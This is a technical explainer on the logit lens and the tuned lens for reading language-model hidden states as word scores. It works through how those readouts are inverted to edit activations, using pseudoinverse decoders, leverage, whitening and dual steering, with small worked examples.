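# Editing language-model activations with the logit lens and the tuned lens

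## How the two lenses read a hidden state as words

The logit lens and the tuned lens read the internal state of a language model as words. A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-2 predicts the next word in stages, and each stage passes the next a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. Each lens turns such a list into scores that rank the words the model might produce. Both methods come from interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks compute internally. Researchers can also use either lens in reverse to edit the numbers. They pick a word, work out which change to the numbers would raise its score, make that change, and let the model continue writing. Errors in how the lens reads the numbers carry over into the edit.

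The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*. The logit lens failed on several newer models, so Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) added a small trained correction for each layer. They presented the result, the tuned lens, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

### From tokens to scores

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. At every position in a text, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

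A language model first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each input token. The vector has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, which Calvin University's teaching notebook *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* examines, and 1,600 in the largest. It then passes through 12 layers in the small model or 48 in the large one. GPT-2 is a transformer, like most language models since, and each of its layers has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the feed-forward part, usually called the MLP, processes each position separately.

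A transformer layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at depth $\ell$ for one token position, also called the activation or the residual-stream vector, and $F_\ell$ is everything the layer computes. A residual connection carries $h_\ell$ forward unchanged, so the layer only has to compute the change to $h_\ell$.

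After the last layer $L$, the model normalises the vector, which brings its numbers to a standard scale, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This fixed matrix holds one vector per vocabulary token. The score of a token, its logit, is the dot product of its vector with the normalised hidden state, so a token scores high when the hidden state points its way. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

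$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L), \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. Raising the second logit from 2 to 4 would give the first two tokens about 49% each.

GPT-2 uses the same table of vectors to turn tokens into vectors and to score vectors against tokens. The Calvin notebook shows the effect by sending the input vector for "her" straight to the unembedding matrix, skipping the layers. The highest-scoring tokens are "her", "hers" and "herself".

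### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the last step of the model early. It takes the hidden state after any layer and treats it as if it were the final one:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

Belrose and colleagues describe the approximation by writing out the real output in terms of the same hidden state:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)\Big)$$

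The logit lens shows the output the model would give if the remaining layers added nothing to the hidden state. This readout is exact at the final layer and approximate at every earlier layer. The lens needs no training.

nostalgebraist tried it on the largest GPT-2 with a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. Then came shallow guesses, words of the right part of speech or register, and then better ones. After "GPT-3, an aut", an early reading was "oreceptor", which later layers turned into the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the lens gave "million" before the model settled, wrongly, on a comma. In most cases the token that the model would finally choose already ranked near the top by the middle layers.

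Intermediate hidden states are not guaranteed to be readable as words. A model could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer and undo the rotations later, which would leave its outputs unchanged but make the intermediate readings gibberish. *interpreting GPT* offers two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Because of the residual connections, each layer's output is its input plus a change, so the vectors tend to stay in the same coordinates unless training favours a switch. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. As nostalgebraist acknowledged, this explanation does not fully fit GPT-2. It would suggest a gradual shift from resembling the input in early layers to resembling the output in late ones, but the input token drops sharply in the readout after the first layer.

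The logit lens failed on other models. With GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. nostalgebraist had found the same problem in 2021 and tried keeping the model's last layer as part of the lens, which only partly helped. With BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and the smallest of Meta's OPT models, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation.

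### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues traced the failures to two faults. The first is bias. Averaged over a large body of text, an unbiased lens would give each token the same probability as the model's final output does. The team measured the departure from this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p_v \log_2 \frac{p_v}{q_v},$$

which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as $q$ puts too little probability where $p$ puts much. For the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B it came to 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of two EleutherAI models of very different size, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. The logit lens was thus favouring some words and neglecting others whatever the text was about.

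The second fault is representational drift, which means that the same information takes a different form at different depths. According to the Tuned Lens software documentation, hidden states may be rotated, shifted or stretched from one layer to the next. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of hidden states, which record how the numbers in the vector vary together, across the layers of Pythia 12B. Two dimensions with very large variance appear at layer 4 and dominate all later layers. Even with those two removed, the matrices become steadily less similar as the layers get farther apart. In many models the last layer changes the pattern abruptly, and the unembedding matrix fits the format of that layer.

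The tuned lens corrects both faults with an affine map, a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant vector, for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for what the skipped layers add on average, where the logit lens assumes zero. The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the last layer. The language model itself stays frozen, and training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution:

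$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,p^{\text{TL}}_\ell\big)\big]$$

The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's own output rather than the word that actually follows in the text. This avoids training the lens to learn facts about language that the model has not learned. But it also trains the lens to use any clues in the hidden state that help predict the output.

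Training the tuned lens takes little compute. A full set of maps for one model took under an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics processors. Each map starts as the identity, so the tuned lens initially matches the logit lens, and is trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Because the tuned lens reuses the model's unembedding matrix, it learns only about 590,000 parameters per layer for GPT-2 small, whereas a new unembedding would need 38.6 million.

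### How well each lens reads

The 2023 paper compares the lenses by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a prediction leaves to choose from. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and of GPT-NeoX-20B, and much lower bias. A tuned-lens map from one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with a modest loss, which tended to be larger when the two layers' covariances were less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and loss). Maps from the base model LLaMA 13B also worked on its chat version, Vicuna 13B, with at most 0.3 bits per byte of extra divergence.

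*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) reports how often the top reading at each layer of GPT-2 small was the token that came next, measured on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. The layers are numbered 0 to 11.

| Hidden state after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| Layer 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
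| Layer 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Layer 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Layer 11 (the model's output) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The tuned lens is more accurate than the logit lens until the end of the model, with the largest gap at layer 6, but in the first half of the model it is right less than a fifth of the time. It ranked the correct token first at some layer for 47% of tokens, while the model's final output was right for only 39%. For about 8% of tokens, later layers therefore displaced a correct top prediction.

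The two lenses also err differently in early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) grouped the top readings in four open models by how common each token is in Wikipedia. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the tuned lens's top readings were among the ten most common tokens, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of these early readings. On the same kind of text, the logit lens mostly gave tokens from outside the thousand most common. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to failed decoding, since a near-random reading will usually be one of the tens of thousands of tokens in that group.

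They interpret the common words as the model's own first guesses, which later layers refine. To check that the training loss hadn't produced these words, they retrained the lens with the weight of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent early reading. That is decent evidence against one kind of artefact, but the common words could still come from the lens falling back on base rates. The lens is trained to predict the model's output, so when a hidden state gives it little information, it does best by predicting common words, whether or not the model itself is "guessing" anything.

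Content words become readable later than function words. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, articles and similar words first became the tuned lens's top prediction at around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. The logit lens can also fail to show a model's answer in the middle layers. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration of Zero-Shot LLM Fake-News Detectors* (2026) applied it to questions with the answers A and B, and the top token in those layers was often an ordinary word instead of either letter.

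### A factual prompt, layer by layer

Balogh followed GPT-2 small through the prompt "In 1969, astronauts landed on the". The hidden state that reaches the last layer's MLP already decodes to "moon", based on information from attention. Five neurons in the MLP then push the readout towards "the" and other function words, ten more lower the scores of wrong candidates, and the roughly 3,000 neurons outside Balogh's catalogue bring "moon" back to the top. According to Balogh, "moon" overtakes "planet" only at layer 10. The depth at which a completion takes the lead varies between prompts. "Lincoln" ranks first after "Abraham" from layer 0, while "second" ranks first after "300,000 km per" only at layer 11.

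When a prompt takes an extra step to answer, the readout may show that step. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) reports that when a model is asked for the capital of Poland, the top token in the intermediate layers is first "Poland". At some middle-to-late layer it switches abruptly to "Warsaw" and stays there through the remaining layers.

Whether such a step is visible can depend on the lens. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) ran both lenses on a much deeper model, using a prompt that requires identifying Mars to reach the answer "red". The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" ranked lower if it appeared at all.

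### Other directions in the same space

Three other tools work on the same hidden states, and researchers use each of them for edits too.

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to hidden states to shift the model's output in a particular way. Researchers usually compute it as the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of texts. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a related kind of vector that is computed differently. In that paper, adding an English-to-French vector changed the model GPT-J's continuation of "The word 'daily' means" from "every day" to "tous les jours".

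A linear probe is a classifier that detects a chosen property, such as positive sentiment, from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. It needs labelled examples and separate training for each layer (Goswami and Bompilwar, 2024, *Lenses*), whereas a lens uses the model's own output vocabulary.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an additional network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large set it has learned. Each feature has its own direction, and people or other models label the features afterwards. The method has scaled to commercial models such as Claude 3 Sonnet.

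### Reading a state and changing it

A hidden state can contain information that no lens reading reveals. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) examined models that count badly. From an averaged hidden state, a linear probe recovered the correct count almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.997$, where 1 is perfect), while the logit lens on the same state was right 23.4% of the time at its best layer. The directions that carried the count were nearly perpendicular to the output vectors of the number tokens (average cosine 0.016), so the unembedding matrix could not reliably turn the count into a numeral. Fine-tuning on counting problems brought the two sets of vectors somewhat closer together, and counting accuracy rose to 51.5%.

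Conversely, a readout may show information that the model does not use. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) uses a tuned lens alongside linear probes and treats both as measures of available information, not as evidence of what the model's own output step computes.

Neither kind of reading affects the model, because the lens works on a copy of $h_\ell$. An edit, by contrast, replaces $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell + \delta$ inside the running computation. Finding a $\delta$ that produces a wanted change in the scores means inverting the lens. Applying the lens again can confirm that the chosen word now ranks first, but this tests only the shortcut from layer $\ell$ to the vocabulary. In the model, the edited vector still passes through all the remaining layers, which may amplify, cancel or transform the change, and the attention parts of those layers carry its effects to later positions in the text.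 The lens's ranking and the model's own are guaranteed to agree only after the last layer, when no computation remains.

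## How to turn a readout into an edit

The logit lens and the tuned lens convert a hidden state into word scores, but neither came with a way to convert the scores back. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) pairs each lens with a decoder, a matrix that turns a list of word scores into a hidden state.

### Encode, edit, decode

Bhalla and colleagues write the hidden state as a row of numbers $x$ and the lens as a matrix $D$. For the logit lens, $D$ is the transpose of the unembedding matrix $W_U$. $D$ has $d$ rows, one for each number in the hidden state, and $V$ columns, one for each token in the vocabulary. Column $d_i$ is the unembedding vector of token $i$. An edit takes four steps.

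1. Encode the state as scores: $z = xD$.
2. Set the score of the chosen token to a multiple of the highest score, $z'_i = \alpha \max(z)$, and leave all other scores alone.
3. Decode the new scores into a state: $\hat x' = z' D^{+}$, where $D^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $D$.
4. Write $\hat x'$ over $x$ and let the remaining layers run. Repeat this at each position while the model generates text.

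The edit strength is $\alpha$. Step 2 sets the new score relative to $\max(z)$ because the effect of a fixed value would vary widely across tokens and prompts.

Step 3 needs a pseudoinverse because $D$ is not square. In GPT-2 small, $D$ has 768 rows and 50,257 columns, so most lists of 50,257 scores do not correspond to any hidden state. The pseudoinverse returns the state whose scores are closest to the requested ones, measured by the sum of squared differences. Bhalla and colleagues use a low-rank version because inverting the whole matrix is often ill-conditioned, meaning small changes in the scores can produce very large changes in the state.

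Bhalla and colleagues point out that overwriting the state in place in step 4 makes the edit affect every later token. The code released with their paper, AI4LIFE-GROUP's *interp_interv*, generates 30 tokens per prompt by default. Its sample command edits Meta's open model Llama 2 7B at layer 18 with $\alpha = 6$.

Sparse autoencoders fit the same scheme because they already have an encoder and a decoder. In step 2, the researcher changes the activation of a learned feature instead of a token's score. Linear probes and steering vectors need no decoding. The researcher adds a multiple of the probe's weights or the steering vector, $v$, to the activation, $\hat x' = x + \alpha v$. Values of $\alpha$ are therefore not comparable across methods, so Bhalla and colleagues compare edits by normalised edit distance, $\lVert \hat x' - x \rVert / \lVert x \rVert$.

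Decoding takes one matrix multiplication. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) uses more computation to find an edit. It searches for the vector that, when added to a frozen model's activations, makes the model assign the highest probability to a chosen sentence. This search accounts for how the later layers process the vector, whereas a lens skips those layers.

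### What decoding loses

Encoding a state and decoding it without an edit should return the original. Bhalla and colleagues measured how far the result differs from the original by dividing the length of the error by the length of the state.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.00005 |
| Tuned lens | 0.32 | not reported | 0.005 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.64 | 0.38 | not reported |

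The GPT-2 autoencoder's reconstruction error was above 1, which is the error you would get by replacing the state with zeros. The logit lens reconstructed the state almost exactly on Llama 2, but with considerable error on Gemma 2, a small open model from Google.

For the logit lens, the low rank can account for such losses. The singular value decomposition splits $D$ into perpendicular directions $u_k$ in the hidden-state space, each with a strength $s_k$ that measures how much the scores respond to it. A pseudoinverse of rank $r$ keeps only the $r$ strongest directions, and encoding followed by decoding gives

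$$\hat x = \sum_{k=1}^{r} (x \cdot u_k)\, u_k .$$

The procedure sets everything in $x$ that lies along the other directions to zero. If this is the only source of error, a figure of 0.52 means the discarded part accounted for about 27% of the squared length of Gemma's hidden state. That part has little direct effect on the word scores, but later layers may use it for other purposes, so the procedure can unintentionally erase information. Adding only the difference $\hat x' - \hat x$ to the original state would avoid this loss.

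When Bhalla and colleagues replaced states with their unedited reconstructions, the models' output was generally about as coherent as usual. But the part of the state lost in reconstruction does inflate the edit distance. That part is perpendicular to anything the decoder can produce, so a logit-lens edit on Gemma 2 has a distance of about 0.52 on average before it changes any score.

### How much of the requested rise survives

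If the decoder keeps all $d$ directions, the reconstruction is exact and the effect of an edit follows from a short calculation. The pseudoinverse is then $D^{+} = D^\top (DD^\top)^{-1}$, which satisfies $DD^{+} = I$. Step 2 raises one score by $\delta = \alpha\max(z) - z_i$. Writing $e_i$ for the list that has 1 at token $i$ and 0 everywhere else,

$$\hat x' = (z + \delta e_i)D^{+} = x + \delta\, d_i^\top (DD^\top)^{-1}.$$

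The state moves along $(DD^\top)^{-1} d_i$, a whitened version of the token's unembedding vector. Whitening shrinks the directions in which unembedding vectors are large or vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little.

Applying the lens to the new state shows what happened to the scores. Every token $j$ has gained

$$\delta f_{ij}, \qquad f_{ij} = d_i^\top (DD^\top)^{-1} d_j .$$

The chosen token gains only the fraction $f_{ii}$ of the rise requested in step 2. This fraction, which statisticians call leverage, lies between 0 and 1. The fractions for all tokens add up to the trace of $D^{+}D$, which equals $d$, so they average $d/V$. For GPT-2 small, that is 768/50,257, or about 1.5%. If the decoder has rank $r < d$, the fractions add up to $r$ instead, so the average is lower.

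The shortfall comes from the least-squares fit. In the edited list, one score is higher and the other 50,256 are unchanged, and no hidden state produces exactly those scores. The pseudoinverse gives every token's score equal weight, so the fit usually leaves out most of the requested increase because that keeps the other scores nearly unchanged.

Of all the moves that raise token $i$'s score by a given amount, the whitened move, along $(DD^\top)^{-1}d_i$, causes the smallest total squared change in scores across the vocabulary. A move along $d_i$ is the shortest in hidden-state space that produces the same rise, but it can change other tokens' scores more.

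A vocabulary of three tokens with two-number hidden states is small enough to check by hand. Let the unembedding vectors be $d_1 = (1,0)$, $d_2 = (0,1)$ and $d_3 = (1,1)$, and let the state be $x = (1,2)$. The scores are 1, 2 and 3, so token 3 leads. To raise token 1, the calculation needs

$$DD^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (DD^\top)^{-1}d_1 = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}\right).$$

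With $\alpha = 2$, the target score in step 2 is 6, 5 above the original score, and the edit moves the state to $(4.33, 0.33)$. With $\alpha = 4$, the target is 12 and the edit moves the state to $(8.33, -1.67)$.

| State | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Pseudoinverse edit, $\alpha = 2$ | 4.33 | 0.33 | 4.67 |
| Pseudoinverse edit, $\alpha = 4$ | 8.33 | −1.67 | 6.67 |
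| Adding $5d_1$ | 6 | 2 | 8 |

At $\alpha = 2$ the score of token 1 is 4.33 instead of 6, because $f_{11} = 2/3$, and token 3 still has the highest score. Token 1 ranks first only when $\alpha$ exceeds 7/3. Adding a multiple of $d_1$ itself never puts token 1 first, because $d_3$ contains $d_1$ and so token 3's score rises by the same amount. The whitened direction can put token 1 first because it also lowers the second number of the state, which affects token 3's score but not token 1's.

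### Why α has to be so large

Any $\alpha$ above 1 makes the chosen token the most dominant feature in the edited list $z'$, as long as the highest score is positive. Bhalla and colleagues say the same of the hidden state, but the example shows that this need not be true of the decoded state, which the remaining layers receive.

The leverage formula gives a rough estimate of the strength the decoded state needs. Suppose the chosen token starts with a score near zero and its unembedding vector overlaps little with that of the leading token after whitening. The chosen token then takes the lead in the lens's output when $\alpha$ exceeds $1/f_{ii}$. For a token of average leverage, this threshold is $V/d$. Bhalla and colleagues used strengths of the same order for the logit lens.

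| Model | Vocabulary size $V$ | Hidden dimension $d$ | $V/d$ | $\alpha$ used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 50,257 | 768 | 65 | 50–130 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 256,000 | 2,304 | 111 | 100–230 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 4,096 | 8 | 0.5–19 |

The match is only approximate, because leverage differs between tokens and the later layers change the effect of the edit. Still, it suggests that much of the difference in $\alpha$ between models comes from the shape of their unembedding matrices rather than from how resistant each model is to editing.

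Another weakness of the rule in step 2 is that it depends on the zero point of the scores, which is arbitrary. Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but changes $\max(z)$, and so the size of the edit. If the scores were −3, −2 and −1, setting $\alpha = 2$ would make the target score −2, which is below the current maximum. Setting the target a fixed amount above the highest score would avoid this problem.

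The formula $z = xD$ also omits the final normalisation, which both lenses apply before the unembedding. Llama 2 and Gemma 2 normalise by dividing the state by its root-mean-square size and then multiplying each number by a learned weight. A researcher can fold the weights into $D$. The division doesn't change the ranking of tokens, but it shrinks the gaps between their scores, and more so as the edit makes the state longer. In the three-token example without normalisation, token 1 leads by 1.67 at $\alpha = 4$, and the lead grows without limit as $\alpha$ increases. Dividing by the root-mean-square size cuts the lead at $\alpha = 4$ to 0.28 and keeps it from exceeding 0.63 at any $\alpha$. The unnormalised formula therefore overstates how far a stronger edit can raise a word's probability.

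### The tuned lens in reverse

In row notation, the scores of the tuned lens are $z = (xA + b)D$, where $A$ is the transpose of the learned matrix $A_\ell$ for that layer. If $A$ is invertible and the decoder keeps all directions, the pseudoinverse of $AD$ is $D^{+}A^{-1}$, and the edited state is

$$\hat x' = x + \delta\, d_i^\top (DD^\top)^{-1}A^{-1}.$$

This is the logit-lens direction, mapped from the coordinates of the last layer back into those of layer $\ell$. If the decoder subtracts the constant $b$, then $b$ cancels out of the direction, but it still affects $\max(z)$ and hence $\delta$.

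The fraction of the requested rise that survives does not change, because $A^{-1}$ and $A$ cancel when the lens reads the edited state. A tuned lens may read the middle layers better, but its decoder achieves the same 1.5% of the requested rise on average in GPT-2 small. Using the inverse is also risky, because $A$ can learn during training to shrink directions that do not help predict the model's output, and $A^{-1}$ stretches those directions. An edit may then contain large components that barely change the lens's output but reach the next layers in full.

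### Adding, removing and swapping lens vectors

Researchers can also edit a state without decoding a whole list of scores. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes three such operations for the Jacobian lens, whose map for each layer is the average measured effect of a hidden state on the model's later outputs. The same formulas work for any lens that multiplies the state by a matrix $M_\ell$ before the unembedding. The lens vector $v_t$ of token $t$ is row $t$ of $W_U M_\ell$, written below as a column like the hidden state $h$. For the logit lens, $M_\ell$ is the identity matrix, so $v_t$ is the token's unembedding vector. For the tuned lens, $M_\ell$ is $A_\ell$. A token's score is $v_t \cdot h$, up to normalisation and any constant term.

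Addition moves the state along the lens vector:

$$h' = h + \alpha v_t .$$

Adding $\alpha v_t$ raises token $t$'s own score by $\alpha \lVert v_t \rVert^2$ and changes the score of every other token $j$ by $\alpha\, v_t \cdot v_j$. The 50,257 lens vectors cannot all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions, so the addition always changes other tokens' scores too. Tokens with long vectors that point in a similar direction may gain more than the chosen token.

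Ablation projects the lens vector out of the state:

$$h' = h - \frac{v_t \cdot h}{\lVert v_t \rVert^2}\, v_t .$$

This sets the token's score to exactly zero, but its probability stays above zero. Ablating token 3 in the three-token example moves the state from $(1,2)$ to $(-0.5, 0.5)$ and gives scores of −0.5, 0.5 and 0. Token 3 drops from first place to second, behind token 2 but still ahead of token 1. If a token's score was negative, ablation raises it to zero. To lower a token's score further, a researcher can add its lens vector with a negative $\alpha$.

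A coordinate swap exchanges a source token $s$ for a target token $t$. It places the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix $B = [v_s\; v_t]$, reads off the coordinates $c = B^{+}h$, which state how much of each vector the hidden state contains, and exchanges them:

$$h' = h + B\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. Multiplying this out gives $h' = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$, so the state moves along the difference between the two vectors by an amount that depends on the state itself. A researcher therefore does not have to choose a strength, although the method allows for an extra scaling factor. The part of the state perpendicular to both vectors stays as it was.

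In the example, the state $(1,2)$ equals $2d_3 - d_1$, so its coordinates are 2 for token 3 and −1 for token 1. Swapping them gives $-d_3 + 2d_1 = (1,-1)$, with scores of 1, −1 and 0. Token 1 now leads, but the two tokens have not exchanged scores, since token 3 falls from 3 to 0 while token 1 stays at 1. Swapping coordinates exchanges the scores only when the two lens vectors have the same length. The swap also requires the source to be present. If the state contains more of the target than of the source, the same formula moves the state towards the source.

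A swap describes the state using coordinates for only two words, whereas the full pseudoinverse takes the whole vocabulary into account. As a side effect, a swap also raises or lowers the score of any other word whose lens vector overlaps with $v_t - v_s$.

### Whitening and the causal inner product

The whitened direction also has a justification that does not depend on least squares. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) derived nearly the same vector by asking how to change one concept in a model's output without changing others.

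A model's probabilities do not determine its coordinates. Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix $C$ and every final hidden state by $C^{-\top}$, the transpose of its inverse, leaves all scores the same. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates this and also subtracts a constant vector from every unembedding vector, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. These transformations can change the lengths of unembedding vectors and the angles between them, so those lengths and angles have no fixed meaning. The effect of adding a raw unembedding vector to a hidden state therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The whitened vector transforms in the same way as the hidden state, so adding it has the same effect in any coordinates that preserve the scores.

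To choose a meaningful geometry, Park and colleagues use pairs of words that differ in one concept. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, and "king" and "roi" differ in language. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as gender and language can. A causal inner product is a way of measuring angles in which the directions of causally separable concepts are perpendicular. Writing $\gamma$ for the unembedding vector of a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, they arrive at

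$$\langle \bar\gamma, \bar\gamma' \rangle_C = \bar\gamma^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \bar\gamma' .$$

The derivation assumes that, for a randomly drawn word, knowing the value of one concept reveals little about the value of a separable concept. Even with this assumption, a family of inner products satisfies the conditions, and Park and colleagues chose the simplest member without a principle that singles it out.

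If $\bar\gamma_W$ is the average difference between the paired words for concept $W$, the vector to add to the hidden state is

$$\bar\lambda_W = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \bar\gamma_W .$$

This closely resembles the direction that the full-rank decoder produces. When the unembedding vectors average to zero, $DD^\top$ equals $V$ times $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$, so requesting an equal increase for "queen" and decrease for "king" moves the state along the causal direction for that pair. Otherwise, the two directions differ by a multiple of one fixed vector.

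Park and colleagues tested the causal direction on Llama 2 7B with prompts such as "Long live the". As they increased the multiplier from 0 to 0.4, "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, and "lady" and "woman" also entered the top five. The balance between "King" and "king" hardly changed, as separability predicts for capitalisation.

These tests changed only the final hidden state, where scores are dot products. The edit therefore shifts the score difference between "King" and "king" by the multiplier times a dot product of two fixed vectors, whatever the prompt. The tests confirm a property of the unembedding matrix, but they do not show how the model's layers respond to an edit.

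*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also questions what the perpendicular directions mean, objecting that the orthogonality Park and colleagues observed occurs practically everywhere, including where it should not. The algebra of whitening supports the objection. Because $D^{+}D$ is a projection, the squares of the overlaps $f_{ij}$ for any token $i$ add up to only $f_{ii}$. If all tokens had equal leverage, the typical cosine between two whitened unembedding vectors would be about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 in Llama 2 7B, which is no more than between random directions. So near-perpendicular concepts are weak evidence that the geometry has captured meaning. The exceptions are more informative, since related concepts, such as verb forms or pairs of languages, did overlap among the 27 that Park and colleagues compared.

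In a follow-up, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, identify a further limit. An edit can hold the difference between two scores constant while both words lose probability to a third. They also consider it a "type mismatch" to add a probe vector $\beta$ to a hidden state, since $\beta$ is a tool for measuring states and not itself a state. Their method, dual steering, finds each small step $\Delta\lambda$ by solving

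$$\mathrm{Cov}[\gamma \mid \lambda]\, \Delta\lambda = \varepsilon \beta .$$

The covariance in dual steering weights each token by its current probability, whereas the pseudoinverse and the causal inner product weight all tokens equally. Dual steering therefore protects the words the model might actually produce. It recomputes the covariance after every step.

The equation may have no exact solution when the model is nearly certain. For example, if only "father" and "uncle" have any probability, the covariance contains no direction from "father" to "mother". Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance makes the equation solvable. The first steps then make the prediction less certain, until words like "mother" have enough probability to affect the calculation.

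Park, Nief and colleagues compared dual steering with plain addition on Gemma 3 4B. In one test, they tried to change the next verb to its third-person form after a sentence fragment ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Plain addition shifted some probability to unrelated tokens such as "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Across their tests, dual steering disturbed unrelated words less overall, though plain addition sometimes did nearly as well when the added vector was an average difference between hidden states.

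Dual steering and the causal inner product have been derived only for the final hidden state. A lens edit in the middle of a model applies the last layer's geometry to a vector that many layers have yet to transform. Both papers leave the geometry of intermediate layers to future work.

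## Why both lenses favour words the model is about to say

A lens edit uses one direction per vocabulary token. The direction for "coffee" represents "coffee comes next" rather than "this text has mentioned coffee" or "the answer depends on coffee". In both lenses, this bias towards upcoming words comes partly from how models learn their unembedding vectors and partly from what their last layers do. The tuned lens's training adds a bias of its own.

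### How the unembedding vectors form

In a model that keeps its unembedding matrix separate from its input table, next-token prediction alone shapes the matrix. Let $n$ be the normalised final hidden state at some position, and $p_v$ the probability the model gives token $v$. Let $y_v$ be 1 if $v$ really comes next and 0 otherwise. With the usual training loss, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the unembedding vector of token $v$ by

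$$\Delta w_v = \eta\,(y_v - p_v)\,n .$$

If "coffee" comes next and the model gave it a probability of 10%, the step adds $0.9\,\eta n$ to the vector for "coffee". If "tea" comes next and the model gave "coffee" 30%, the step subtracts $0.3\,\eta n$ from that vector. Over many steps, training adds states from positions just before "coffee" and subtracts states from positions where the model wrongly predicted it. Positions just after "coffee" contribute little, because the model rarely predicts the word twice in a row. Practical optimisers rescale these steps but use the same gradient.

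GPT-2 and Gemma have tied matrices, meaning they use the same matrix for input and output. The vector for "coffee" therefore also receives gradients when the model reads the word, which could weaken the output bias. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that the output role still dominates. They compared tied and untied versions of the open model OLMo-1B, after fitting the linear map that best aligned each pair of matrices. The tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied output matrix and 0.525 with the untied input matrix. The same comparison between GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) and Pythia-2.8B (untied) gave 0.637 for the output matrix and 0.507 for the input matrix.

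The two OLMo models were trained on different versions of their dataset, so tying may not account for the whole difference. But Lopardo and colleagues also traced the bias to an imbalance early in training, when the gradients from the output side are much larger than those from the input side. Scaling up the input gradients reduced the bias.

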